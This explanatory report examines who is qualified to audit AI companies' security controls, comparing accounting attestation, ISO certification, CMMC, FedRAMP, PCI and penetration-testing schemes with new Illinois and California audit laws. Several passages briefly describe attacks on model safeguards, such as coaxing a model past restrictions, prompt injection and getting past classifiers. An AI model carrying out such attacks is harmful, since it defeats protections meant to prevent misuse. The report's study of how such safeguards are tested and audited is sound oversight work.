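# Who is qualified to audit the security controls of AI systems, and how examiners and specialists share the work

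## What does it mean to audit the security controls of an AI system?

Companies that build or run AI systems use security controls to protect their trained models, the data and code behind them, and customer records. These controls are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit theft, tampering, intrusion or misuse. Examples include a rule about who may log in to a server and a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone culture a pathogen. In an audit, an outsider uses evidence to find out whether the controls do what the company claims.

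*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more fully, as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. "Assurance" is a technical term that the accounting profession has defined in great detail, and much of the vocabulary that people now apply to AI companies comes from accountants.

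### The parts of an assurance engagement

In an assurance engagement, an independent party gathers evidence about a claim, measures the claim against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to others. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* sets the international rules for engagements on matters other than past financial results. National bodies reissue the standard, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did in 2022. American accountants work under their own rules, but the main ones are based on the international standard, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

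Suppose a company sells access to a language model and states that from January to June, nobody could copy the model's weights out of its data centre without the approval of two people. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A bank that wants to use the model asks the company to prove its claim.

The company is the responsible party, since it runs the controls and answers for them. The examiner, called a "practitioner" in accounting standards, is the licensed or accredited person or firm that signs the conclusion. The bank is an intended user, and an insurer or a regulator might be one too. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, points out that two of these parties can belong to one organisation, as when a board wants assurance about operations that management runs.

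The subject matter is the set of controls over copying. The standard distinguishes these controls from the company's statement assessing them, and the examiner concludes whether that statement is free of material misstatement. Usually the company assesses its own controls first and the examiner checks the result, but in a "direct" engagement the examiner does the assessment.

Criteria are the benchmarks against which someone judges the controls. Under the international standard, they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must have access to them. In the example, the criteria would have to specify who counts as an approver, whether approval must come before the copy, and whether a backup is a copy. "Industry-leading security" would be too vague. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors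 of listed companies. Under its attestation standard *AT Section 101*, accountants should decline an engagement when the criteria are too subjective for competent people to reach reasonably consistent measurements. They also may not offer a weaker form of assurance on the same criteria.

The standards call the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness. Even a thousand log entries are poor evidence if the engineers under scrutiny can edit the log. The examiner states the conclusion in a written report. If the claim holds in all material respects, the conclusion is unmodified. If there is a material but contained problem, the examiner writes that the claim holds "except for" that problem. If the problem is pervasive, the conclusion is adverse. If the company has withheld important evidence, the examiner may have to decline to give a conclusion.

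### Design, operation and degrees of confidence

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because nobody followed it. Auditors test for these separately. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing controls over financial reporting, explains most clearly how they do this, and its logic also applies to security.

Design effectiveness means that the control would meet its objective if competent people operated it as prescribed. The rule about two approvers has a design flaw if one engineer can open a second account and approve his own request. Operating effectiveness means that the control ran as designed and that the people running it had the authority and competence to do so. To test this, the examiner might sample the copies made between January and June and check each for both approvals.

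The standard ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually yield, from least to most: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Testing over a longer period yields more evidence than testing over a short one. A SOC 2 report, which gives customers a certified public accountant's attestation on a service company's controls over security and related matters, comes in two types. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a type 2 report also covers their operation (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017).

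Under AS 2201, a control can count as effective even if it sometimes deviated from its design, because internal control offers reasonable, not absolute, assurance that a company meets its objectives. This allowance is sensible for invoices, where one missed signature seldom distorts a large company's accounts, but it fits model weights poorly because a single unapproved copy may cause all the harm the control was meant to prevent.

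Examiners also commit to different levels of confidence in their conclusions. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level, and the examiner expresses it as an opinion that the controls operated effectively in all material respects. Limited assurance is a lower level that requires less evidence, and the examiner states only that nothing came to light to suggest that the controls failed to meet that standard. In American usage, according to CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, an examination aims at reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance.

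The gap between them is wide. Under the standard as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants publishes it, a limited engagement may lean on questions to staff and on analysis of aggregated data, with little or no testing of controls, and the report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable engagement would have given. For security this matters more than the mild word "limited" suggests, because a reader may be getting little beyond what the company's own engineers told the examiner. Neither level translates into a percentage; whether the confidence is "meaningful" is for the examiner to judge. (Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for audits of the companies that train the most capable models.)

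### Five services that people call an audit

When an AI company announces that outsiders have audited its security, it may have bought any of five services, which justify quite different conclusions about its security.

| Service | Who concludes | What they conclude | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A licensed accountant | Whether the company's claim about its controls holds against stated criteria | Customers, partners and regulators who know the system; for some reports, anyone |
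| Certification of a management system | An accredited certification body | Whether the company's way of managing security or AI conforms to a published standard | Anyone who relies on the certificate |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Each reader; the accountant only reports findings | What follows from the findings | The parties who agreed on the procedures |
| Penetration test | Security testers | Which attacks got through, and how | Mainly the company that ordered the test |
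| Model evaluation | AI researchers or a government institute | What a model can do, or tends to do, under given tests | Mainly the developer, and the public so far as someone publishes the results |

The usual attestation report for a technology company is the SOC 2. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco-Best's written testimony on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, a type 2 report contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management, and the accountant's opinion, tests and test results. The criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but the accountant judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. What the report covers therefore depends partly on what the company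 has promised its customers. A developer that has promised to keep customer data private, but nothing about its weights, could plausibly earn a clean report that hardly covers the weights. A related report, SOC for Cybersecurity, generally covers the whole organisation and is suitable for general readers, whereas a SOC 2 report may go only to parties who understand the system.

Certification instead examines a management system, roughly the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which a company runs some part of its affairs. BSI, the British standards body, describes certification under the governing standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, as independent demonstration that the system conforms to specified requirements and can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives. DQS, a company that sells certification for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing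 AI, describes a two-stage audit, a certificate if the company conforms, and periodic surveillance afterwards. ANSI, the American standards institute, ranks third-party certification above both a company's audit of itself and a customer's audit of its supplier, because the certifier has no stake in the outcome. That independence is valuable, but a certificate is evidence about how a company chooses and maintains its controls, and only indirect evidence that a particular control worked in a given month.

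In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client, and often others, agree in advance on exactly what the accountant will do. The accountant might compare the list of people with access to the weights on 1 March with the staff register, and report every name that appears on only one of them. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the accountant reports the procedures and findings, but gives neither an opinion nor the negative assurance of a review. International standards therefore do not classify this service as assurance. American standards classify it as attestation, so a company can truthfully advertise an "attestation report" that contains no conclusion.

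Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Brundage and colleagues describe them as looking for failures that nobody anticipated and chaining small weaknesses together, whereas an auditor with a checklist would ask whether the company meets each documented requirement. Testers often help fix what they find, then try again. Their results are the most direct evidence of whether a defence holds, but a test alone doesn't answer an outsider's questions, because the client sets the targets and the time allowed. The report also usually goes to the client, so the service is closer to consulting than to assurance.

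Model evaluators measure the model itself, such as whether it can write working attack code or tends to deceive. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, that they worked under confidential contracts, each with its own terms, and that they seldom assessed mitigations or controls on the platform around the model. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous enough to be worth stealing without testing whether anyone could steal it.

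The results of one service can inform another, and an examiner may use a penetration test as evidence, but their reports should not be confused. For example, under AT Section 101, an accountant hired solely to help an organisation improve its privacy controls should not issue a report expressing assurance that the controls are effective. Those standards contain no equivalent rule for security firms or research groups, which can call their work an audit without meeting any of the requirements above.

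### What there is to protect

Brundage and colleagues count among the security risks of AI companies the theft of model weights, the theft of research and customer data, and the sabotage of highly capable systems. Sorted by what an attacker would go after, the assets fall into four groups, each with many possible controls, of which one will do as an illustration:

- The weights. A company can require two people to approve any copy that leaves the protected network.
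- Training data and code. Someone who alters them can plant a flaw in every model that the company later trains. A typical control is review by a second person before any change takes effect, with a record that nobody can quietly rewrite.
- The serving infrastructure, that is, the machines and software that run the model for customers. Here the company can restrict administrators' access and log every session.
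- The model's behaviour under attack. Users try to talk a model into doing what its developer forbids, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. A common defence is a classifier, a second model that screens requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones.

The controls on the first three are ordinary IT controls, even where the asset is new. Access rights, change approval and logging are familiar to auditors of information systems, and the methods of AS 2201 suit them well. An automated access rule works the same way each time. Under the standard, automated controls are generally lower in risk if the general IT controls around them work.

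Classifiers and refusal training belong to another class, model safeguards, which limit what a model will do for a user. Most auditors have never tested one, and even experienced testers would find them hard to audit. An examiner can read an access rule and work out what it forbids, but nobody can yet tell from a model's weights which requests it will refuse. This leaves the examiner little basis for testing the safeguard's design, which is supposed to come before testing its operation. Sampling is also less useful, because a classifier that handled 500 ordinary requests correctly may still fail on a request an attacker writes after studying its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues observe that red-teaming, in which friendly testers try to break a system, is only as effective as the testers are skilled. Competent people using the same criterion are supposed to reach materially similar measurements,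 but two capable teams using different techniques may report very different failure rates for the same safeguard. "The model resists misuse" may therefore be a claim on which an accountant should decline to report.

Auditing some safeguards takes both general audit skills and specialist knowledge. For a classifier, an ordinary auditor can establish whether it was switched on for all traffic, who had the power to disable it, and whether anyone reviewed its alerts. Judging whether it catches a competent attacker requires someone who knows how such attacks work.

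The person who can judge an AI system's security controls is seldom the person who signs the audit report. The international standard distinguishes assurance skills from expertise in the subject matter. It requires the partner in charge to have extensive training in assurance and to know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. Accountants learn assurance skills in their profession, where they are also licensed and supervised. The people who can tell a sound model safeguard from a weak one have mostly learned to do so in security teams and AI laboratories. Few of them have a licence to sign an attestation report, a duty to follow assurance standards, or a regulator who checks that they do. An outsider who reads the report needs both the authority to sign and the ability to judge the controls behind it.

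## Who may audit security controls under existing schemes?

Each existing scheme authorises someone to sign one kind of document for one purpose, and nobody holds a general licence to audit security controls. Each scheme tests for the competence its founders thought necessary for its purpose. Most of the schemes are older than the AI systems that customers now want audited.

| Who signs | Who grants the right | What competence the scheme tests | Who supervises | What they sign |
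|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified public accountants (SOC 2) | State boards, which license the person and the firm | Accounting, auditing and tax, with information systems as an option | State boards, and other accountants through peer review | An opinion on a company's controls |
| Certification bodies (ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001) | A national accreditation body, to the firm | Auditing of management systems, plus the technical field of the standard | The accreditation body | A certificate of conformity |
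| Assessors of US defence suppliers (CMMC) | One body for the firm, another for the person | Knowledge of the defence requirements, and the security of the firm itself | The scheme's accreditation body and the Pentagon | A certificate of status |
| Assessors of cloud services for US agencies (FedRAMP) | An accreditation body and the programme, to the firm | Inspection practice and the federal requirements | The same two | A report on which an agency bases its decision |
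| Payment-card assessors | A council that the card companies founded, to firm and person | Knowledge of the card-security standard | The council | A report and an attestation of compliance |
| Penetration testers (CHECK and CREST) | A UK government agency (CHECK) or a membership body (CREST), to firm and person | Practical skill in attacking systems | The same bodies | A test report |
| Holders of personal AI certificates (AAIA and AAISM) | A professional association, to the person | Knowledge of AI audit or AI security management | The association | Nothing |

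### Certified public accountants

Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) may issue a SOC 2 report. Chris Giles, a senior manager at the accounting firm MJD, says this is because the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the attestation standards and the SOC 2 criteria, and reserves the service for licensed firms. He adds that the restriction mainly applies to signing the report. The testers need not be CPAs, and his own firm prefers a mixed team.

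According to Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), the institute designed SOC 2 because customers of companies such as payroll processors and cloud providers had often asked accountants for reports on controls unrelated to financial statements, and no existing report fitted. The article recommended SOC 2 to accountants as a chance to expand their services. It also advised them to make sure they knew enough about the subject before accepting such work, a requirement they could meet by using specialists.

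A state board of accountancy issues the CPA licence to candidates who have a degree and supervised experience and pass the Uniform CPA Examination. The board licenses firms separately. The examination has compulsory papers on auditing and attestation, financial accounting, and tax and regulation. Since 2024, candidates have chosen a fourth paper from three options. One option, Information Systems and Controls, covers IT security and SOC engagements, but candidates who choose tax planning instead get the same licence. No paper requires candidates to break into a network or attack a model. The licence is therefore good evidence that its holder understands audit evidence, independence and reporting, but almost no evidence that they understand AI security.

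That leaves the professional duty to turn down work that one isn't competent to do. An accountant would find it hard to judge their own competence in AI, because there is little settled practice to measure it against. *AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust* (Brown, 2026) summarises a talk by Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, to one of the institute's committees. Anburaj said that frameworks for auditing IT had matured, but that organisations were still inventing their own for AI, and she described AI audits as "a new muscle" for many in the profession.

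Other accountants check a firm's work through peer review. AICPA (2025) tells members that a firm should enrol by the date of its first report of a kind the programme covers. The first review is ordinarily due 18 months after that, with further reviews every three years. A new firm can therefore sign SOC 2 reports for a year and a half before its first peer review. Because every SOC 2 engagement is an examination, these firms get the more extensive of the two kinds of review. The reviewers interview staff, check training records and independence declarations, and test a cross-section of engagements. They then give an opinion on whether the firm designed its quality controls properly and whether its staff followed them.

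A firm can pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. After a poor grade it may have to retrain staff or pay an outsider to check its reports before it issues them. A firm that repeatedly gets poor grades can lose its enrolment, and the institute publishes the fact.

In the AICPA's peer review programme, a team reviewing SOC 2 work should include someone with SOC 2 experience. If nobody has it, the team may bring in a SOC specialist, who needs at least five years of recent experience in public accounting and 500 hours of SOC examinations. The AICPA criteria for these specialists don't require experience of attacking or defending computer systems, though review teams may also consult IT experts. Peer review can establish that an accountant tested what he claimed to have tested and documented it properly, but it is a much weaker check on whether he picked the right things to test. Reviewers also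 check compliance with American standards only, so if an American firm reports under ISAE 3000, nobody in the programme tests whether it followed the international rules.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the danger that firms using outside software platforms will produce SOC 2 engagements in volume, with the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client. The AICPA now warns peer reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough to reveal this. If a firm's timetables look unreasonably short, the reviewer may pull about five engagements from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Copied engagements count as "nonconforming", and the firm will probably get a worse grade. The remedy is sensible, but it implies that a pass from an earlier year, when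 the reviewer may have opened only one SOC 2 file, deserves less weight than customers have probably given it.

SOC 2 work seems to be a small speciality within the profession. Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, searched 24,041 peer review records and confirmed 261 firms as SOC 2 auditors, though its count may well miss some. CertPro's *SOC 2 Attestation*, a vendor's page, reports that the institute has announced an investigation into allegations of unlicensed firms selling SOC 2 audits and will refer offenders to state boards.

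### Accredited certification bodies

Certification bodies get their authority to issue certificates from a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, which assesses them and can suspend them. They must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules on impartiality, competence and procedure for anyone who certifies management systems. Each certification body selects, trains and monitors its own auditors, so the auditors hold no personal licence from the accreditation body. The standard also requires that people at the certification body who took no part in the audit decide on the certificate.

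Accreditation is usually optional for certifiers. ISO, the international standards organisation, does not certify anyone, and companies without accreditation can generally sell certificates against its standards. A customer who cares about the auditor's competence has to check that the certifier is accredited and that the accreditation covers the standard on the certificate.

General rules for certifiers can't cover what auditors should know about every technical field, so each field has a supplement. ISO/IEC 27006-1 is the supplement for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate must assess its risks, choose controls, compare them with a reference list of 93, and justify any it left out. Its auditors need to know security well enough to challenge those choices.

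ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, but the supplement for bodies that certify against it, ISO/IEC 42006, did not appear until July 2025. In between, certifiers had no common rules on what an auditor of AI management should know. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets generic technical requirements for a certifier's staff, and its longest clause on competence sets specific technical ones. Other clauses cover how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and how a certifier may use outside auditors and technical experts. An annex sets binding rules on audit time. These rules may matter as much as the clauses on competence, because even a well-qualified auditor can do little if the certifier has sold the client too few days. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body may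 use the standard to assess a certifier.

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only scheme in the table that requires an organisation to show that its auditors understand AI before it signs off on an audit. However, these auditors examine how a company governs its AI. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from the Estonian standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the difficulties that the standard addresses. An auditor could be strong on all four without knowing how someone might steal model weights from a data centre. That subject fits better under ISO/IEC 27001, whose auditors can qualify without having studied AI. Even if a developer holds both certificates and its auditors met both sets of competence rules, it is quite possible that nobody on either audit knew enough about AI security to examine it.

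### Assessors of US defence suppliers

Governments and industries that want one particular thing protected often approve assessors themselves. For example, the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified government information. At Level 1, suppliers assess themselves. At Level 2, they assess themselves for some contracts and hire a private assessor for others. Government assessors carry out Level 3 assessments.

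The federal regulations for the private firms, in eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, set security requirements well beyond those for an accountant's licence. The government reviews the firm for foreign ownership and influence, and everyone who takes part in assessments must clear a background investigation. Government assessors then examine the firm's own systems against the Level 2 requirements, so that it can't assess suppliers against requirements it doesn't meet itself. Within 27 months of authorisation, the firm must also comply with ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. An assessment team has at least two certified assessors, and another certified assessor from outside the team reviews the work. The firm issues the certificate, hears the supplier's first appeal and keeps its records for six years.

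The Cyber AB (2026), a nonprofit and the scheme's only accreditation body, authorises these firms. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security managers, certifies the individual assessors. In August 2026 the Cyber AB counted over 110 authorised firms, about 80 per cent of them small businesses, and over 1,100 certified assessors. About 2,000 suppliers had obtained a Level 2 certificate from a private assessor since early 2025.

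DoD Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had no process for verifying that the accreditation body authorised only firms that met all the requirements. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* counts twelve of these requirements. The department therefore could not have ruled out that unqualified firms got through and did harm, though the finding doesn't show that this happened.

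People in and around the scheme disagree about how thorough the assessments are. In an interview for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), Thomas Graham of Redspin, one of the private assessors, denied that they were checklist exercises. He said the assessor needs validated evidence for 110 requirements and 320 associated objectives. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Host that he disliked the scheme's "check the box" approach and would rather the Pentagon offered its suppliers penetration tests and helped them fix what the tests find.

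The Cyber AB's account of the government assessment it had to pass gives Greenwalt some support. It wrote risk assessments to match "assessor keyword requirements" and adopted particular wording because someone had strongly recommended it as a way to pass. But it also admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the mock assessment and the government assessment that followed. It suggests this was because security staff who report a gap to their own managers are reporting what looks like their own failure. The Cyber AB exists to accredit outside assessors, so it has an interest in favouring them, and its remark about keywords is more credible because it goes against that interest.

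In two memoranda dated 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) scheme, which would have made private assessment a condition of many contracts from 10 November. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that officials were to remove requirements for private Level 2 assessments and for Level 3 from solicitations, and from existing contracts as these came up for modification. Suppliers must still protect the information the scheme covers and assess themselves, and the government will assess a selected few. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed the scheme's cost and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

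MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass. By then a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause continued. As a result, new defence contracts don't currently require the certificate that more than a hundred firms have qualified to sign.

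### Assessors for cloud services and payment cards, and penetration testers

FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for cloud services that federal agencies use. Its assessors are firms that must be recognised by the programme and accredited to ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard that CMMC also uses. A FedRAMP assessor tests the service and signs a report, which an official reads before deciding whether the government can accept the risk. This division is useful because the assessor only has to establish the facts, while someone with public authority is responsible for the decision. A defence supplier that stores sensitive data with a cloud provider has to work out whether the provider's FedRAMP status counts under CMMC, and The Cyber AB complains that the changing status of several FedRAMP versions makes this confusing.

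The card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council without government involvement. The council approves assessor firms and the people who work in them, known as Qualified Security Assessors. Candidates must already hold a recognised certificate in information security and another in auditing. They then take the council's own training and examination, and requalify every year. Assessors sign a report and an attestation on whether a merchant or payment processor meets the card-security standard. The standard also requires penetration tests, but the tester doesn't have to be a Qualified Security Assessor. The council evidently thought that judging compliance and breaking into systems would often take different people.

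In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, runs a scheme called CHECK for penetration tests of government systems and critical infrastructure. It approves the testing companies, and a qualified team leader must run each test. Testers must prove practical skill and hold security clearance because the work can expose them to sensitive information. CREST, an international nonprofit body, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers. Its practical examinations require candidates to find and exploit weaknesses in systems rather than answer multiple-choice questions.

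A buyer who hires a CHECK or CREST tester can be fairly confident that the tester knows how to attack a network. But the buyer receives an ordinary penetration test report. It contains no opinion on whether the controls worked over a period of time, and neither scheme trains its testers to form one.

These practical examinations also developed around networks and web applications. The skills they test apply to the servers that store model weights and the accounts of engineers who can copy the weights, but less well to model safeguards. Getting past a classifier may take only patience and a good grasp of how language models respond to odd phrasing, rather than an exploit.

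### Personal certificates in AI audit and AI security

In 2025, ISACA introduced two certificates with AI in their names. Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for people who already hold an audit qualification, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor or a CPA licence. The examination covers the governance and risks of AI, how organisations develop and run AI systems, and the tools and techniques for auditing them. Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for people who hold an established security certificate, either Certified Information Security Manager or CISSP. It covers the governance of an AI security programme, AI risk management, and AI technologies and controls.

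The best feature of the AAIA and AAISM credentials is their entry requirements. Candidates must already have passed a serious examination, in auditing for the AAIA and in security for the AAISM. However, neither credential requires candidates to get past a model's safeguards. Both examinations are multiple-choice, so they can test whether someone knows what a prompt injection is (an instruction hidden in text that a model reads), but not whether they could carry one out against a system whose owner has tried to prevent it.

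Neither certificate authorizes its holder to issue audit reports or certify organizations. AAIA holders cannot issue a SOC 2 report except through a CPA firm, and they cannot grant an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in their own name. They may work for organizations that do both, and the AAIA may help them get the job.

ISACA also certifies the individual assessors for CMMC, and a federal regulation requires them to hold its certificate to serve on an assessment team. No comparable rule mentions AAIA or AAISM. The difference comes from regulation, not from the content of the exams. A state that registers AI auditors could add such a requirement, and the certificates would then matter much more.

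### Licensing the firm, the person, or the skill

It makes sense to license firms, because a firm can carry insurance, keep working papers for six years, separate auditors from reviewers, and still exist when a customer wants to complain. But expertise in AI security belongs to individuals, and many firms may have only one or two people with it. If those people resign, a CPA firm's licence stays valid, and its next peer review may be almost three years away. A certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 is in a somewhat better position because it has to match auditors to the technical field, although it does the matching itself.

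A personal certificate gives some evidence of what an individual knew on the day of the examination, and it stays with them from job to job. It doesn't guarantee that they are independent of the company they examine, that they have enough time, or that a colleague will review their conclusions before they go out. CMMC and the payment-card council therefore approve both the firm and the person, and CMMC also inspects the firm's own network. That inspection looks worth copying for audits of the best AI models, whose weights a capable state would surely like to steal, because an auditor who keeps a detailed description of a developer's defences on a badly protected laptop makes the developer less safe.

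CHECK and CREST account for most of the tests of practical skill, but their reports offer no assurance to outsiders. Outsiders rely on SOC 2 reports and certificates, which are signed by organisations whose staff have mostly shown that they know auditing rules and the requirements of a standard. That knowledge is enough to audit access lists and change approvals, but no scheme that authorises someone to sign an assurance conclusion requires the signatory to be able to attack a model safeguard.

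## Whom do the new AI laws accept as an auditor?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. In September, California became the first to regulate who may perform AI audits. Neither state required auditors to hold an existing licence or certificate. Each set its own criteria for who is qualified to audit, and the European Union had already set others.

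| Regime | Must a developer have an audit? | Who qualifies | Independence | Access | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large | A third party with "demonstrated competence" | No financial interest on either side | All materials reasonably necessary | Compliance, deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts |
| California AB 1405 | No | Anyone who registers and follows the rules | No relationship likely to impair objectivity, and no audit of one's own work | No right of access | Results, remedies, limits and gaps in the evidence |
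| California SB 813 | No | An auditor that the state designates as expert | No control by, or dependence on, the audited company | No right of access | Its own methods and funding, once a year |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation for companies that signed, with exceptions | Evaluators with expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | Independent and external | Adequate access, information and time | Results that support the developer's own report |
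| EU AI Act | An evaluation, if the Commission decides on one | Experts in AI whom the Commission appoints | Independent of every AI provider | The model, and its source code if necessary | Findings for the Commission |

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, which the act defines as those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A large frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first meets these thresholds if that is later. California and New York regulate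 frontier developers in much the same way but require no audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Governor JB Pritzker probably signed the act on 6 July, though law firms disagree about the date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that he signed on a Monday, which matches 6 July.

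The auditor must have "demonstrated competence". According to Latham & Watkins, this includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no AI specialists on its permanent staff could then qualify if it had hired some before. A group of AI researchers could also qualify without an accountant. Levi and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the auditor's competence must include the technical expertise itself. A firm that contracts experts for each job would be more likely to qualify under the first reading.

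Both readings refer to expertise in safety, which differs from expertise in security. Someone who has spent years measuring whether models can help a chemist make a nerve agent is an expert in the safety of frontier models, but may never have reviewed an access log. The wording seems to allow that person to supply all the technical expertise for an audit that also covers the protection of model weights.

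The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Levi and colleagues. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, and they have separate attestation standards for other subjects. If the legislature meant the phrase in this technical sense, AI auditors would have to follow rules written for financial audits. It more likely meant any established standards that fit the work, which would give a research group considerable freedom to choose among them.

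Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. Disclosure is useful because a ban on financial interests doesn't cover other ties, such as an auditor's friendship with the developer's head of security.

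The act makes security part of the audit indirectly, by requiring large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and the auditor checks whether the company complied. A company that describes demanding controls is therefore held to a higher standard than one that describes modest ones, much as the scope of a SOC 2 report depends on what a company has promised its customers. The auditor concludes only whether the company "substantially" complied, and describes material deviations, which should surely include a single unapproved copy of the weights.

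The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real authority. Accountants are used to this work, which requires little knowledge of AI.

Latham & Watkins report that the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid taking notes, making copies or removing anything. These restrictions protect secrets but make an audit harder to check afterwards, because an examiner's working papers are the main evidence that the examiner did the work. It is also unclear whether "materials" includes the running system, which an auditor would need in order to attack a classifier.

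The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- the assessment of internal controls
- the names of the audit's personnel
- their conflicts of interest, and the procedures for managing these
- the audit's methods, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

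Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. So the officials who enforce the act start with a redacted copy, and the developer initially decides what to redact.

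The developer also chooses the auditor. The attorney general, who enforces the act through the courts, appears to be the first official with the power to question that choice. A company that doesn't get the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalties fall on the developer, so they give auditors little reason to be candid about their own competence.

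Latham & Watkins expects the rules to exclude many candidates at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. The firm suggests that developers look at cybersecurity auditors and SOC 2 firms that could learn about frontier models before 2028. That seems realistic for auditing access controls and change approvals, but the audit duty begins less than 18 months after the governor signed the act, which is little time to build a team that can judge model safeguards.

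### California: a register of AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates the people who sell audits, but neither law requires any company to have one. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (*AB 1405*, 2026, enacted text published by CalMatters).

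A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Whether a security audit counts therefore depends on why the control exists. California already requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework requires two approvals for every copy of the weights, an audit of that control is probably a covered one. A bank that sends someone to check the same control under its own contract with the developer may not need a registered auditor. A penetration test done only to see how far an attacker could get probably also falls outside the law.

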